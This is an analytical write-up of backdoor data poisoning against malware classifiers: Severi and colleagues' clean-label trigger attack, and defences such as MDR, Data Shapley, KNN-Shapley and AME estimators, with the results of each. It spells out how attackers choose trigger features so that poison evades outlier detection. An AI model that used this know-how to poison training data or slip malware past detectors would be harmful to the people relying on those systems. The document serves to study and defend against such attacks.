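Severi and colleagues presented their clean-label attack at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2021. The attacker contributes harmless programs that carry a trigger, then puts the same trigger in malware.

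These models classify a file using measurements such as its size, without running it. The trigger must override everything else in a malicious file, so it needs features that strongly influence the model. The attacker can find those features by summing SHAP values over many files.

The attacker must also choose values for those features. In the *independent* attack, the attacker picks each value separately, preferring values that are rare or that barely push the classifier towards either class. Few ordinary files have such values, so the training data contains few counterexamples to the link the poisoned files create between those values and the "benign" label. In the *combined* attack, the attacker uses values that already occur together in real benign files and already push the classifier towards "benign", so the poisoned files look much more like ordinary ones. In the Windows data, independent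 triggers no longer matched any real file after three or four features, while combined triggers of up to 32 features still matched hundreds or thousands.

### How well the attack worked

Severi and colleagues ran their main experiments on EMBER, a public dataset that describes each Windows program by 2,351 features. Its training set has 600,000 labelled files, half of them benign. The table below shows the success rate of attacks that used an eight-feature trigger against a LightGBM model with 100 decision trees. The rate covers only malware that the model detected before the attack.

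| Poisoning rate | Independent, rare values | Independent, weakly aligned values | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 68% | 69% | 50% |
| 0.5% | 79% | 90% | 63% |
| 1% | 85% | 97% | 76% |
| 2% | 98% | 100% | 82% |

Accuracy on clean files changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on average. With 16 features and 1% poison, all three versions succeeded more than 99% of the time.

Against a neural network, the combined attack was the most effective. With 16 features and 1% poison, it succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 63% and 66% for the independent versions. Northeastern University lecture slides associate the independent attack with stronger memorisation of the trigger, but that fits the tree ensemble better than the neural network. More poison didn't always help the attacker. When poisoned files rose from 3,000 to 12,000, the success rate of the 16-feature trigger with weakly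 aligned values fell from 79% to 46%.

These results assume that an attacker can change any feature, which is unrealistic because the program still has to run. Severi and colleagues found 17 features that they could alter in real Windows files. With only these features and 1% poison, the two independent attacks succeeded against LightGBM 41% and 44% of the time, while the combined attack, which blended in best, succeeded only 17% of the time.

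Some files could not carry the trigger, mostly because they were already larger than the size it required. Of 100 malicious programs, 47 could carry the LightGBM trigger and still behaved maliciously in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running suspect software. Of 100 benign programs, 75 could carry it, and none of these became malicious. Severi and colleagues consider this enough for an attack, since the attacker needs to poison only a small share of the files.

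The attacker doesn't need access to the victim's model. A trigger designed with SHAP values from the neural network also worked on LightGBM, where a 1% poisoning rate cut accuracy on triggered malware by about 82 percentage points. In the most restricted test, the attacker had no access to the victim's model, had only a fifth of the training data and could alter only the 17 features. In this test, the combined attack lowered accuracy by about 11 points at a 1% poisoning rate and 40 points at 4%.

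The combined attack also worked on other kinds of files, using a 30-feature trigger for each. On Contagio, a set of 10,000 PDF documents, it succeeded 79% of the time with 1.5% poison. On Drebin, a dataset of about 129,000 Android apps, it succeeded 57% of the time with 2% poison.

### Why searching for unusual files was not enough

Severi and colleagues also tested three existing ways to remove the poison, none of them based on Shapley values. They applied each method to the 32 most important features:

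- Isolation Forest splits the data at random and flags files that quickly become separated from the rest.
- Spectral signatures flag files that lie far out along the main direction in which the data vary.
- HDBSCAN looks for dense clusters, which files with the same trigger might form.

The training set contained 6,000 poisoned files and 300,000 clean benign files. The poisoned files' triggers used the 17 alterable features. The table shows the share of poisoned and clean benign files that each method removed when the target model was LightGBM.

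| Method | Independent attack, rare values: poison removed | Independent attack, rare values: clean files removed | Combined attack: poison removed | Combined attack: clean files removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDBSCAN | 64% | 34% | 27% | 38% |
| Spectral signatures | 16% | 15% | 5% | 15% |
| Isolation Forest | 100% | 4% | 3% | 3% |

Deleting benign files at random would remove about the same share of the poison as of the clean files. By that standard, spectral signatures were almost useless against the independent attack. None of the methods did noticeably better than chance against the combined attack, and HDBSCAN and spectral signatures did worse, removing a larger share of the clean files than of the poison.

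Isolation Forest removed all the poison from the independent attack, and the retrained classifier recognised 99% of triggered malware. But it also removed about 11,000 clean files, and it worked this well only when restricted to the most important features. It found about 1% of the poison when run on all features.

Isolation Forest measures how unusual a file is, but the combined attack produces files that aren't unusual. *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) reproduces this contrast on newer data. MDR relies on two other clues: the poisoned files share a set of values, and those values make the classifier more likely to call a file benign.

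### How MDR groups the files

MDR first discards features that hardly vary across the dataset. If nearly every file has the same value for a feature, two files sharing that value is weak evidence that they are connected. In very sparse data such as Drebin, where each feature is either present or absent, this step might remove a rare feature that belongs to the trigger, because a feature present in 1% of apps has a variance of only 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099.

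The defender then uses a surrogate model to compute SHAP values for each file. MDR keeps only the features that push the surrogate strongly towards "benign" and records their values in that file as a short list, such as {size = 7,340; version = 12; links = 3}.

For SHAP values to expose the independent attack, the surrogate must have learned the backdoor. The attacker chose rare or weakly aligned feature values, which a model trained on clean data wouldn't particularly associate with benign files. Severi and colleagues found that a clean neural network often misclassified almost all benign files that carried a trigger. A model trained on the poisoned data can learn to associate the trigger's values with benign files, and its SHAP values can then show that association. The combined attack starts from values that already look benign, so some of its trigger may appear in the lists even if the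 surrogate has barely learned the backdoor.

Correct labels still make the trigger harder to see. In the earlier example of a benign file, the trigger's value was 0.24. If eight features shared that value equally, each would receive 0.03, and ordinary features of the file could easily score higher. How much of the trigger appears in the list therefore depends on the cutoff for a "strongly" benign feature.

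MDR next compares the lists. The similarity of files i and j is the number of pairs they have in common:

Similarity(i, j) = |D(i) ∩ D(j)|

where D(i) is the list for file i. Both the feature and its value have to match, so two files with sizes of 7,340 and 7,341 bytes get no credit for being close. For a trigger that repeats exact values, this is an advantage, because merely similar programs won't match on many features.

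The similarities define a graph in which each file is a point and the number of shared pairs is the weight of the line between two files. The Louvain algorithm then divides the graph into communities, which are groups with more weight inside them than one would expect by chance. It does so by searching for a division with a high *modularity*:

Q = Σ [W(c)/W − (K(c)/2W)²]

The sum runs over all communities c. W is the total weight of the lines in the graph, W(c) is the weight of the lines inside the community, and K(c) is the sum of the line weights at each file in it, added over all its files. The first term measures how much of the graph's weight lies inside the community, and the second is the amount expected if the lines were placed at random.

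Suppose three poisoned files each share three pairs with one another, two clean files share two pairs, and one poisoned file shares one pair with one clean file. The total weight is 9 + 2 + 1 = 12. If the poisoned and clean files form separate communities, the modularity is

Q = 9/12 − (19/24)² + 2/12 − (5/24)² ≈ 0.25

Q is zero if all five files form one community, or if the poisoned file connected to a clean file joins the clean community. Separating the poisoned files from the clean ones is better than either division.

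The Louvain algorithm starts with each file in its own community and moves files one at a time to neighbouring communities when this raises Q. It then treats each community as a single point and repeats the process, which avoids trying every possible division. Unlike the k-means clustering that Schulth and colleagues used on heatmaps, it doesn't require the number of groups to be set in advance. This matters for benign software, which comes in far more than two kinds. But in a large graph, maximising modularity can merge a small, tight group with a bigger neighbour, so a small number of poisoned files might not be placed in a separate community.

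Comparing every pair of files also takes a lot of memory. The 300,000 benign files in EMBER form about 45 billion pairs, and storing a four-byte similarity for each would take 180 gigabytes. The published code for *Make Data Reliable* lists a machine with 96 gigabytes of memory. For a dataset the size of EMBER, a defender would have to leave out weak connections or compare only some of the files.

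### From a suspicious group to a trigger

A community of similar files may be harmless. For example, hundreds of programs that one company built with the same tools would share many feature values. To tell poison from ordinary similarity, MDR takes the feature-value pairs that link the files in each community, writes them into the feature vectors of known malware, and runs the model on the result. It treats the community whose pairs lower the malware score most as suspicious.

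Suppose the surrogate gives a sample of malware an average score of 0.95, where 1 means certainly malicious. Adding the shared pairs from one community lowers the score to 0.90, those from another lower it to 0.82, and those from a third lower it to 0.10. MDR selects the third community. The test imitates the attacker, who will add the trigger to malware, and it resembles the last stage of MISA, which pastes suspicious pixels into clean images.

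Some community will always have the lowest score, even in a dataset without poison. There it might consist of ordinary programs whose shared features really are good evidence that a file is harmless. The conference slides by Wang and colleagues describe this step as a comparison between communities and give no threshold below which to conclude that there is no attack.

Once it has a suspicious community, MDR tries to identify the trigger itself. It gives each pair, and each combination of pairs that it tries, a score:

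score = occurrences inside the suspicious community / occurrences outside it

The table shows how this works with invented numbers.

| Candidate | Files inside | Files outside | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 30 | 2 | 15 |
| Pair B | 40 | 400 | 0.1 |
| Pair C | 35 | 70 | 0.5 |
| Pairs B and C together | 30 | 1 | 30 |

Pair A is concentrated in the suspicious community and looks like part of a trigger. Pair B occurs in more of the community's files, but it is ten times as common outside, so by itself it looks like an ordinary property of benign software. Pair C also gets a low score, but B and C together get the highest score in the table because almost no file outside the community has both. Scoring combinations is essential against the combined attack, in which the attacker chooses values that are common in benign files.

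There may be too many combinations to try them all. A list of 17 pairs has 131,071, and a list of 40 has more than a trillion. Wang and colleagues mention moving a window along the list, which presumably limits the search. The score also needs a special rule for a combination that never occurs outside the community, such as a perfectly separated independent trigger, because the formula would otherwise divide by zero.

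Finally, MDR removes every file in the dataset that carries the identified trigger. This is more precise than deleting the whole suspicious community, which may contain clean files. It also removes poisoned files that the Louvain algorithm put in the wrong community, as long as they carry the trigger.

MDR can remove all the poisoned files without identifying the complete trigger. Suppose the real trigger has eight pairs and MDR finds five of them. Every poisoned file contains those five, so MDR removes all of them, along with any clean files that contain the same five. If MDR finds all eight but wrongly adds a ninth, it will miss every poisoned file that lacks the ninth.

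This tolerance is useful because decision trees may need only some of the trigger's features to identify poisoned files. The other features might then get low SHAP values and never appear in the lists. MDR can still succeed if the features that do appear distinguish poisoned files from clean ones.

### What the tests found

Wang and colleagues tested MDR on poisoned versions of EMBER and Contagio, using both the independent and the combined attack. *Make Data Reliable* reports in its abstract that MDR removed more than 99.0% of the poisoned files, with a false positive rate below 0.1%, across different datasets and attack conditions.

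On the EMBER dataset that Severi and colleagues used to test defences, this would leave fewer than 60 of the 6,000 poisoned files. If the false positive rate refers to the benign files, MDR would remove fewer than 300 of the 300,000 clean ones. The reported results are a very large improvement on Isolation Forest, which removed more than 11,000 clean files from that dataset and still failed against the combined attack.

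Even 60 files might matter, however. They would be about 0.01% of the training set, far below the attack table's lowest rate of 0.25%. But *Narcissus* reports successful attacks on images with 0.05%, so there is no obvious level below which poison becomes harmless. A defender should retrain the classifier and measure how much triggered malware it recognises, as Wang and colleagues did, rather than rely on poison recall alone.

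Severi and colleagues found that the trigger in a combined attack can match hundreds or thousands of real files. MDR would remove those too, because it removes every file that carries the trigger. If 1,000 of 300,000 benign files matched, the false positive rate would be 0.33%, more than three times the reported limit of 0.1%. To stay below that limit, MDR must have been tested on triggers that occur naturally in fewer files, or have used some additional feature that distinguishes the poison.

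The published code tests a dataset with no attack, the independent attack and the combined attack separately, but the abstract gives the same two limits for all attack conditions. It doesn't report the poison recall for the combined attack alone, the number of files that MDR removes from a clean dataset, or the share of triggered malware that the retrained classifier recognises. The clean-dataset number would be especially useful because MDR always finds some community with the lowest malware score, even in clean data. Most defenders don't know whether their data contain poison, so they need to know how much harm the method does to a clean dataset.

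Wang and colleagues also repeated their tests for both attacks with different surrogate models and different deployed models. They conclude that MDR doesn't rely on any specific model, though the abstract gives no figures for individual models. The choice of deployed model should matter little because MDR produces a cleaned dataset that any classifier can learn from, although classifiers can still differ in how strongly they respond to the poison that remains.

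Changing the surrogate is a harder test because the SHAP values and the malware test depend on what that model has learned. The attack's ability to transfer between LightGBM and the neural network helps, since either model can expose a backdoor that both have learned. But a surrogate that learns the backdoor poorly could miss poison that a more susceptible deployed model would learn well. The combined attack with 17 features is a difficult case because it succeeded only about 15–17% of the time against either classifier when 1% of the data was poisoned. Its trigger might not lower the malware score much more than the values shared by a harmless community do.

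There is little sign that other researchers have examined these results. Two years after MDR appeared, Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* that they knew of only one defence for security settings, an unrelated method called Nested Training. Severi had also led the work on the attack that MDR was designed to stop.

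### What MDR takes for granted

MDR's most important assumption is that the poisoned files share one trigger. If an attacker used ten different triggers, each in a tenth of the poisoned files, they would form ten smaller groups with fewer connections between them. The procedure selects one suspicious community, so it might find one trigger and leave the other nine. A defender could run it again on the remaining data, but would need a rule for when to stop, or repeated runs would eventually delete ordinary software.

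The trigger must also use exactly the same values in every file and push the surrogate towards "benign". It's reasonable to require the push towards "benign", since a trigger that doesn't have this effect on the deployed classifier can't help malware evade it. But an attack doesn't have to repeat exact values, as those in the experiments do, because a classifier could also learn to respond to a range of values. File sizes that differed by a few bytes might have the same effect on the classifier, but MDR would find no matching pair.

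The defender also needs known malware to test each community's values on, but a malware dataset already contains many examples. In EMBER, at least 40 antivirus engines had flagged each malicious file, so these files would be reliable enough for the test even if the benign half contained poison.

The steps Wang and colleagues describe do not require a trusted set of benign files. This is an advantage because, as Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues explain, confirming that nobody has tampered with a program may take expensive expert analysis, whereas almost anyone can check whether a photograph has the right label. MDR avoids that expense by training the surrogate on the poisoned data and testing it on the known malware.

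Even perfect cleaning might not stop every triggered file. *Data Sanitization Approach to Mitigate Clean-Label Attacks Against Malware Detection Systems* reports that malware from a recent clean-label attack often evaded an unpoisoned classifier. This seems to depend on the trigger. In tests by Severi and colleagues, after Isolation Forest removed all the poison from the independent attack, the retrained classifiers recognised at least 99% of triggered malware, so those triggers had almost no effect without the poison. A combined trigger is more likely to keep some effect because its values occur together in real benign files and, even before the attack, counted as evidence that a file was harmless.

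## Can the Shapley values of training examples identify the poison?

MDR uses the SHAP values of features to work out the trigger, then removes every file that carries it. Data Shapley instead gives each training example a value, so a defender could rank the dataset and inspect one end of the list. Which end to inspect depends on the payoff, and with some payoffs the poison is at neither end.

### What the payoff can show

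*What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) proposed Data Shapley as a fair way to value the data that people contribute to a model. The value of an example depends on the rest of the training set, the learning algorithm and a performance score. The payoff of a group of examples is the score of a model trained on that group alone, and the Shapley formula turns these payoffs into a value for each example.

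Shapley values for training examples are usually computed from accuracy on clean test data, which a backdoor is designed not to change. If adding a poisoned example to any subset of the other training examples left that accuracy unchanged, its Shapley value would be exactly zero.

But nearly every example has a Shapley value close to zero. Suppose a classifier trained on 50,000 images is 90% accurate on ten equally common classes, where guessing would give 10%. The efficiency axiom requires the values of all the images to add up to the difference, 0.8, so the average value is 0.000016. A defender therefore can't find the poison by looking for values near zero and has to hope that it ranks below the clean images.

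Shapley values may well identify dirty-label poison. An example's Shapley value averages its effect over small training sets as well as large ones, and a stop sign labelled "speed limit" can do real damage in a set of twenty images, even if it does none in a set of 50,000. Clean-label poison is harder to identify this way, because a correctly labelled speed-limit sign with a sticker on it still helps a model to recognise speed-limit signs.

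A low value is also weak evidence of tampering. Ghorbani and Zou trained a gender classifier on face photographs, 21% of them of women, and valued each photograph by its contribution to accuracy on a more balanced set. Every photograph with a negative value showed a man, presumably because the training set already had too many men.

The defender can instead define the payoff as the model's tendency to assign the attacker's label to a particular triggered input. The poison then has high values, even if it is correctly labelled, because nothing else in the training set produces that mistake. But the defender must already have a triggered input. An anti-malware company might get one when an analyst finds a malicious program that the classifier labelled benign. Data Shapley with this payoff can therefore be used to investigate an attack that someone has noticed, but not to check whether a new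 dataset is safe.

### Many poisons, little credit each

Even with the right payoff, the credit for a backdoor may be divided among so many examples that each gets little. Suppose the training set contains k interchangeable poisoned examples, and any m of them are enough to install the backdoor. The payoff is 1 if a group contains at least m of them and 0 otherwise. When examples are added in random order, the payoff jumps from 0 to 1 when the m-th poisoned example is added. Each of the k poisoned examples is equally likely to be the m-th, so each has a Shapley value of 1/k, while each clean example has a value of 0.

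The result doesn't depend on m. Whether the backdoor needs 10 of 250 poisons or 200 of them, each is worth 0.004.

Leave-one-out, a simpler measure, is the drop in payoff when one example is removed from the full training set. If k is greater than m, the remaining k − 1 poisons still install the backdoor, so every poison scores zero. The attacker can therefore hide all the poison from this test by adding one more poisoned example than the attack needs.

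Real backdoors have this kind of redundancy. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* describes an experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, with 50 poisoned images among 50,000. Randomly deleting up to half the training data had no effect on the model's score for the attacker's label. With 20 poisoned images, influence functions, a fast approximation to leave-one-out, put only two of them among the 190 highest-scoring images. Retraining without individual images didn't help much, because many of the poisoned images had effects nearly as small as those of clean ones.

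*Scalability vs. Utility* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2019) compares leave-one-out scores and Shapley values mathematically for stable learning algorithms, which respond less to any one example as the training set grows. The upper limit on the gap between two examples' leave-one-out scores shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of examples. For Shapley values, the upper limit is larger by a factor of 1 + log(N − 1), or about 12 when N is 50,000. Shapley values therefore have more room to separate good examples from bad ones, but an upper limit doesn't show that they will.

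### Estimating the values by sampling

Ghorbani and Zou estimate the values with *truncated Monte Carlo*, which is permutation sampling with training examples as the players. Each step retrains the model with one more example. To save time, the method stops partway through an order once the payoff is within a set tolerance of its value for the full training set, and records a contribution of zero for the remaining examples.

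Truncation works because an extra example matters less as the training set grows. Ghorbani and Zou based the tolerance on how much a model's score varies when they resample the test set. If the payoff is attack success, stopping early introduces little error, since the backdoor is already working by then. If the payoff is clean accuracy, any harm a poisoned example does late in the order counts as zero.

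Ghorbani and Zou tested the method on examples with wrong labels but no trigger. They describe wrong labels as a simple form of poisoning. They flipped 600 of 3,000 labels in a spam dataset and 100 of 1,000 in each of two image datasets, one of flowers and one of clothing. Checking examples in order of Shapley value, lowest first, found the wrong labels with fewer inspections than leave-one-out needed. On two of the three datasets, leave-one-out did about as well as checking at random.

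Sampling noise is a bigger problem when the credit is split among many poisons. With 250 of them, each random order gives a contribution of 1 to one poison and zero to the other 249. After 100 orders, about two-thirds of the poisons would still have an estimate of exactly zero.

In the idealised game, a score of 0.004 would be enough to identify a poisoned example, because no clean example would score above zero. In practice, training the same network twice gives slightly different results. Suppose the payoff typically varies by 0.05 between runs. A contribution is the difference between the payoffs of two runs, so its typical error is about 0.07. Averaging over 100 orders reduces the error to 0.007, which is still nearly twice the score the defender is looking for. Reducing it to 0.001 would take about 5,000 orders, each of which can require as many training runs as there are examples.

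A general guarantee is more demanding still. According to *Variance reduced Shapley value estimation for trustworthy data valuation* (2022), the estimate for one example will be within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of orders is at least

T = r² log(2/δ) / 2ε²

where r is the range of the contributions. For r = 1, an error of 0.002 and 95% confidence, T is about 461,000. This is enough in the worst case, and fewer orders will often do. But Wu and colleagues found that truncated Monte Carlo could handle only about a thousand examples, and only with simple models such as logistic regression and shallow networks. Reducing the cost is still a research topic: *Fast-DataShapley* (2025) trains a separate model to predict the values.

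### An exact formula for nearest neighbours

A K-nearest-neighbour (KNN) classifier stores the training examples and labels a new input by looking at the K examples most similar to it. *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019) showed how to compute the exact Shapley value of every training example for such a classifier, without sampling. The payoff for a group S of training examples is the number of correctly labelled examples among the K members of S nearest to the test input, divided by K, where "correctly labelled" means having the test input's correct label.

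To derive the formula, number the training examples from 1 (nearest to the test input) to N (farthest). The farthest example can be among the K nearest only if fewer than K others have arrived before it. In a random order that happens with probability K/N. When it does, the example adds 1/K if its label is correct and nothing if it is wrong. Its value is therefore

s(N) = c(N) / N

where c is 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one.

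We can compare two adjacent examples in the ranking, i and i + 1, by adding each in turn to the same group S. If S already contains K examples nearer than i, neither is among the K nearest, so both contribute zero. Otherwise, either one would join the K nearest and displace the same example, so the difference between their contributions depends only on their labels and equals (c(i) − c(i + 1))/K.

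It remains to find how often S contains fewer than K of the i − 1 nearer examples. Under the Shapley weights, the number it contains is equally likely to be anything from 0 to i − 1. The probability is therefore min(K, i)/i, which gives the recursion

s(i) = s(i + 1) + (c(i) − c(i + 1))/K × min(K, i)/i

The defender starts with the training image farthest from the test input and works towards the nearest. In an example with K = 2, the test input is a clean stop sign, and one of the five training images is a poisoned stop sign with a sticker and the false label "speed limit".

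| Rank | Training image | Label | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Speed-limit sign | Speed limit | 0/5 | 0 |
| 4 | Speed-limit sign | Speed limit | 0 + 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Stop sign | Stop | 0 + 1/2 × 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | Stop sign with sticker | Speed limit | 1/3 − 1/2 × 2/2 | −1/6 |
| 1 | Stop sign | Stop | −1/6 + 1/2 × 1/1 | 1/3 |

One of the two nearest images has the right label, so the payoff for the full set is 1/2, and the values add up to that payoff. Only the poison has a negative value.

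Changing the payoff reverses the result. Suppose the test input is a stop sign with the sticker, the poisoned image is now its nearest neighbour, and the payoff counts neighbours labelled "speed limit". The recursion then gives the poison a value of 0.37, the highest of the five, and gives each clean stop sign −0.13.

When there are many test inputs, the defender averages each example's values over all of them, as the additivity axiom allows. Sorting the examples by distance takes most of the time, so the time for each test input grows only slightly faster than the number of examples. Jia and colleagues ran their algorithms on datasets of up to ten million examples. Their exact method was up to a thousand times faster than Monte Carlo sampling. *Threshold KNN-Shapley* (2023) introduces a variant whose running time grows in proportion to the size of the dataset.

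The original payoff divides by K even when a group has fewer than K members, so a single correctly labelled example alone scores only 1/K. In *A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"*, Wang and Jia (2023) replaced it with a payoff that better reflects how KNN classifiers perform. With the new payoff, they identified mislabelled examples more accurately on most of their datasets.

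### A nearest-neighbour stand-in for a deep network

Wu and colleagues use a KNN classifier, which is rarely used in practice to recognise images, as a surrogate for the network that the defender wants to train. They pass each image through MobileNet, an image classifier already trained on other data, and compare the resulting features instead of the raw pixels. They call the Shapley values computed this way *KNN-Shapley*.

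KNN-Shapley only roughly approximates a neural network's Shapley values. Wu and colleagues trained a network on 1,000 handwritten digits, estimated the examples' Shapley values with a slower method that has proven error limits, and compared them with KNN-Shapley. The rank correlation was 0.08, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. It rose to 0.22 when they grouped the examples by the slower method's values and compared the groups' averages. So if KNN-Shapley finds bad data, it is probably not because it reproduces the network's Shapley values.

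They tested it on what they call watermark removal, which reverses the usual roles. A data contributor plants examples in order to prove later that a model was trained on their data, and the model's trainer tries to remove those examples. The pattern-based version is technically the same as a backdoor. The contributor adds one pattern to a set of images, labels them all as one class, and later checks whether the model gives that label to new images with the pattern.

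Wu and colleagues marked 10% of the images in three datasets. They changed pixels in the corner of 1,000 clothing images and 10,000 handwritten digits, and blended the word "TEST" into 1,000 photographs of faces. They then checked the images from lowest value to highest and plotted the share of marked images found against the share checked. KNN-Shapley did best overall. Truncated Monte Carlo did about as well on the clothing images but took far longer. On the digits and faces, neither Truncated Monte Carlo nor leave-one-out produced any values within three hours.

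In the instance-based version, the contributor plants abstract pictures that share no pattern and are unlike anything else in the dataset. Each has an arbitrary label, and the contributor later checks whether the model has memorized those same pictures. Wu and colleagues made them 10% of a set of 10,000 digits and 3% of each of two sets of 3,000 images, one of everyday objects and one of house numbers.

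Averaging each image's value over all the test inputs failed to separate the planted pictures from the ordinary images on the digits, because both had low values for some inputs. Wu and colleagues replaced the average with the maximum, which they call *max-KNN-Shapley*. An ordinary image of a seven is useless for recognising most digits but valuable for recognising a similar seven. A planted abstract picture isn't close to any test image, so even its highest value is low. On all three datasets, discarding the images with the lowest maximum removed more of the planted pictures than any other method they tried.

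### Triggers or wrong labels?

These results show that KNN-Shapley can find poisoned images, but not that it responds to the trigger. In the pattern-based tests, the contributor labels every marked image as the target class, whatever it shows. MobileNet, which has never been trained on the poisoned data, still represents a 7 with a few bright pixels in the corner much like any other 7. The image therefore sits among the other sevens with the wrong label, and the recursion lowers its value. KNN-Shapley was also the best method when Wu and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels in the clothing dataset without adding a pattern.

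The poisoned stop sign in the five-image example could be replaced with a genuine speed-limit sign that carries the sticker and is correctly labelled "speed limit". The three training images of speed-limit signs then each have a value of 1/3 when the test input is a clean speed-limit sign and they are its nearest neighbours, and zero when the test input is a clean stop sign. No average or maximum of these values can separate the poison from the other two images.

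Max-KNN-Shapley would probably do worse against clean-label poison than against the abstract pictures it was designed for, because a recognisable speed-limit sign is bound to be useful for some test image.

Attackers who distort their poisoned images, as Turner and colleagues did, may make them easier to detect. When Ghorbani and Zou added white noise to 10% of their dog and fish photographs, the Shapley values of the noisy images fell, and more so as the noise increased. A distorted poisoned image with a correct label might lose value in the same way, but so would any harmless blurred photograph.

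LAVA values training examples without training a model. It measures the distance between the training set and a clean validation set, using both features and labels, and scores each example by how much giving it more weight would increase that distance. In tests that include backdoored images, LAVA reports better detection of bad data than earlier valuation methods, with a fraction of the computation. But distance from clean data is again a measure of quality. A clean-label image with a small trigger may be close to the validation images with the same label, unlike a stop sign labelled "speed limit", which is far from the validation images of speed limit signs.

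An experimenter could test whether a Shapley-based method detects triggers by relabeling two equal sets of images, adding the trigger to only one set, and comparing how many images the method finds in each. If the numbers are equal, the trigger contributes nothing to detection.

### Random subsets and a sparse regression

*Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) uses a payoff that responds to triggers, the score that a model gives to the attacker's label on one misclassified input. It defines the *average marginal effect* (AME) of a training example as the average change in this payoff when the example is added to a random group of the others. To draw the group, one picks a probability p from a chosen distribution, then includes each of the other examples with probability p.

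If p is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the AME equals the Shapley value. Every group size from 0 to N − 1 is then equally likely, and so are all groups of the same size, which is how the Shapley value weights them. With any other distribution, the AME still satisfies symmetry, additivity and the null-player axiom, but the values need not add up to the total payoff.

In the experiments, p comes from a short list such as 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. One value would not be enough, because the defender doesn't know how many poisons the backdoor needs and so can't know which p will show their effect. Suppose there are 20 interchangeable poisons and any five install the backdoor. Adding a poison changes the payoff only if exactly four of the other 19 are already present. That happens 22% of the time when p is 0.2, but 5% when it is 0.4 and 0.7% when it is 0.5. On the CIFAR-10 data with 50 poisons,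 using only p = 0.5 found just 3% of the poison.

The estimator draws many random subsets, trains a model on each and records the payoff. It then fits a linear formula that predicts the payoff based on which examples the subset contained. Datamodels, a related method from the same year, also fit such a formula. Each example is entered as 1/p if it was in the subset and −1/(1 − p) if it wasn't, up to a constant. This scaling makes each example's entry average zero for every p, so the fitted coefficients are proportional to the AMEs.

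With 50,000 examples, ordinary regression would need at least 50,000 models. The estimator uses LASSO instead, which chooses the coefficients β to minimise

Σ (y − Xβ)² + λ Σ |β|

Here y holds the payoffs, X records which examples were in each subset, and λ sets the strength of a penalty on the size of the coefficients. The penalty pushes most coefficients to exactly zero, which suits a problem where only a few examples caused the mistake. If k of the N training examples have an effect, the number of models needed grows as k log N, so doubling the dataset adds only a fixed number of models for a given k.

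LASSO can still pick out clean examples by chance, especially with few models. The estimator guards against this with *knockoffs*, which are dummy examples. Each real example gets one, and the same random process decides whether the dummy counts as present, but no model ever trains on it. A dummy can get a positive coefficient only by luck. The method subtracts each dummy's coefficient from that of its real partner, after replacing negative coefficients with zero, and looks for a threshold t at which

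(number of differences at or below −t) / (number at or above t) ≤ q

The top line estimates how many clean examples pass the threshold by chance, so q limits the share of false positives. In the main experiments, q is zero.

### How much poison the estimator found

The table averages results over several misclassified inputs. Where the examples came in natural groups, such as all the images from one web location, the experimenters treated each group as one player. In some tests, they saved time by briefly retraining the full model on each subset instead of training from scratch. The numbers of models are approximate.

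| Data and attack | Poisoned players | Training | Models | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, red square | 50 of 50,000 images | From scratch | 12,500 | 96.9% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, red square | 50 of 50,000 images | Retrained | 18,700 | 97.5% | 87.1% |
| CIFAR-10, red square | 20 of 49,970 images | From scratch | 2,500 | 95.3% | 58.8% |
| CIFAR-10, red square | 20 of 49,970 images | Retrained | 15,000 | 99.0% | 64.8% |
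| ImageNet photographs, visible mark | 5 of 5,025 sources | Retrained | 740 | 100% | 78.0% |
| Amazon reviews, neutral sentence | 11 of 1,000 sources | Retrained | 2,600 | 99.0% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-10, Poison Frogs | 10 of 4,960 images | Last layer only | 980 | 96.1% | 100% |
| Handwritten digits, false labels | 10 of 3,578 writers | From scratch | 1,900 | 100% | 78.9% |

Precision, the share of flagged players that are poisoned, is above 95% throughout. This is impressive for so little poison, since 20 images are 0.04% of the CIFAR-10 training set. Some of this precision comes from knockoffs. In the retrained CIFAR-10 test with 50 poisons, adding knockoffs to LASSO raised precision from 76% to 97.5%, while recall fell only from 90% to 87%.

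Poison Frogs is the only clean-label attack in the table, and the estimator found all of its poison. This supports the argument that a payoff based on the attack can be used to find correctly labelled poison. But Poison Frogs makes the model misclassify one chosen image and has no trigger, so it isn't backdoor poisoning in the usual sense. The test was also relatively easy, because the training set was smaller and only the network's last layer could change.

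Recall is the weaker figure, and it matters more because the poisoned images are redundant. A recall of 54.4% leaves about 23 of the 50 poisoned images in the CIFAR-10 set. In the earlier experiment, the backdoor still worked after half the data was deleted at random, which removes about half the poison. A defender who deleted only the flagged images and retrained might therefore still have a backdoored model. Repeating the procedure, or combining the results for several triggered inputs, could find more of the poisoned images.

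The method finds the poison that caused one particular misclassification. Another test used three triggers in the CIFAR-10 data, with 20 poisoned images each. Given an input with one of the triggers, the estimator picked out the poison for that trigger with a precision of 96–97% and a recall of 66–90%. This would help an investigator tell attackers apart, but the method would miss a trigger that nobody has yet seen in use. A misclassification may also be an ordinary error. The estimator then returns the training images that caused it, which tend to look like the input, and somebody has to judge whether they are poison.

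The paper also compares several estimators on 1,000 handwritten digits, with attack success on a whole set of triggered images as the payoff. Each estimator could train 1,024 models. The AME estimator and a version of KernelSHAP that also uses LASSO did equally well, and both beat truncated Monte Carlo. With 1,024 models, plain permutation sampling covers only one order of the 1,000 examples, in which one or two poisons may receive nearly all the credit.

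Training the models is the most time-consuming step. Training one CIFAR-10 model from scratch took 108.5 seconds, so training 12,500 in sequence would take about 16 days. Retraining took 7.9 seconds per model, or about 41 hours for 18,700. The defender has to do this only once per dataset, because the same models can be used for every suspicious input found later.

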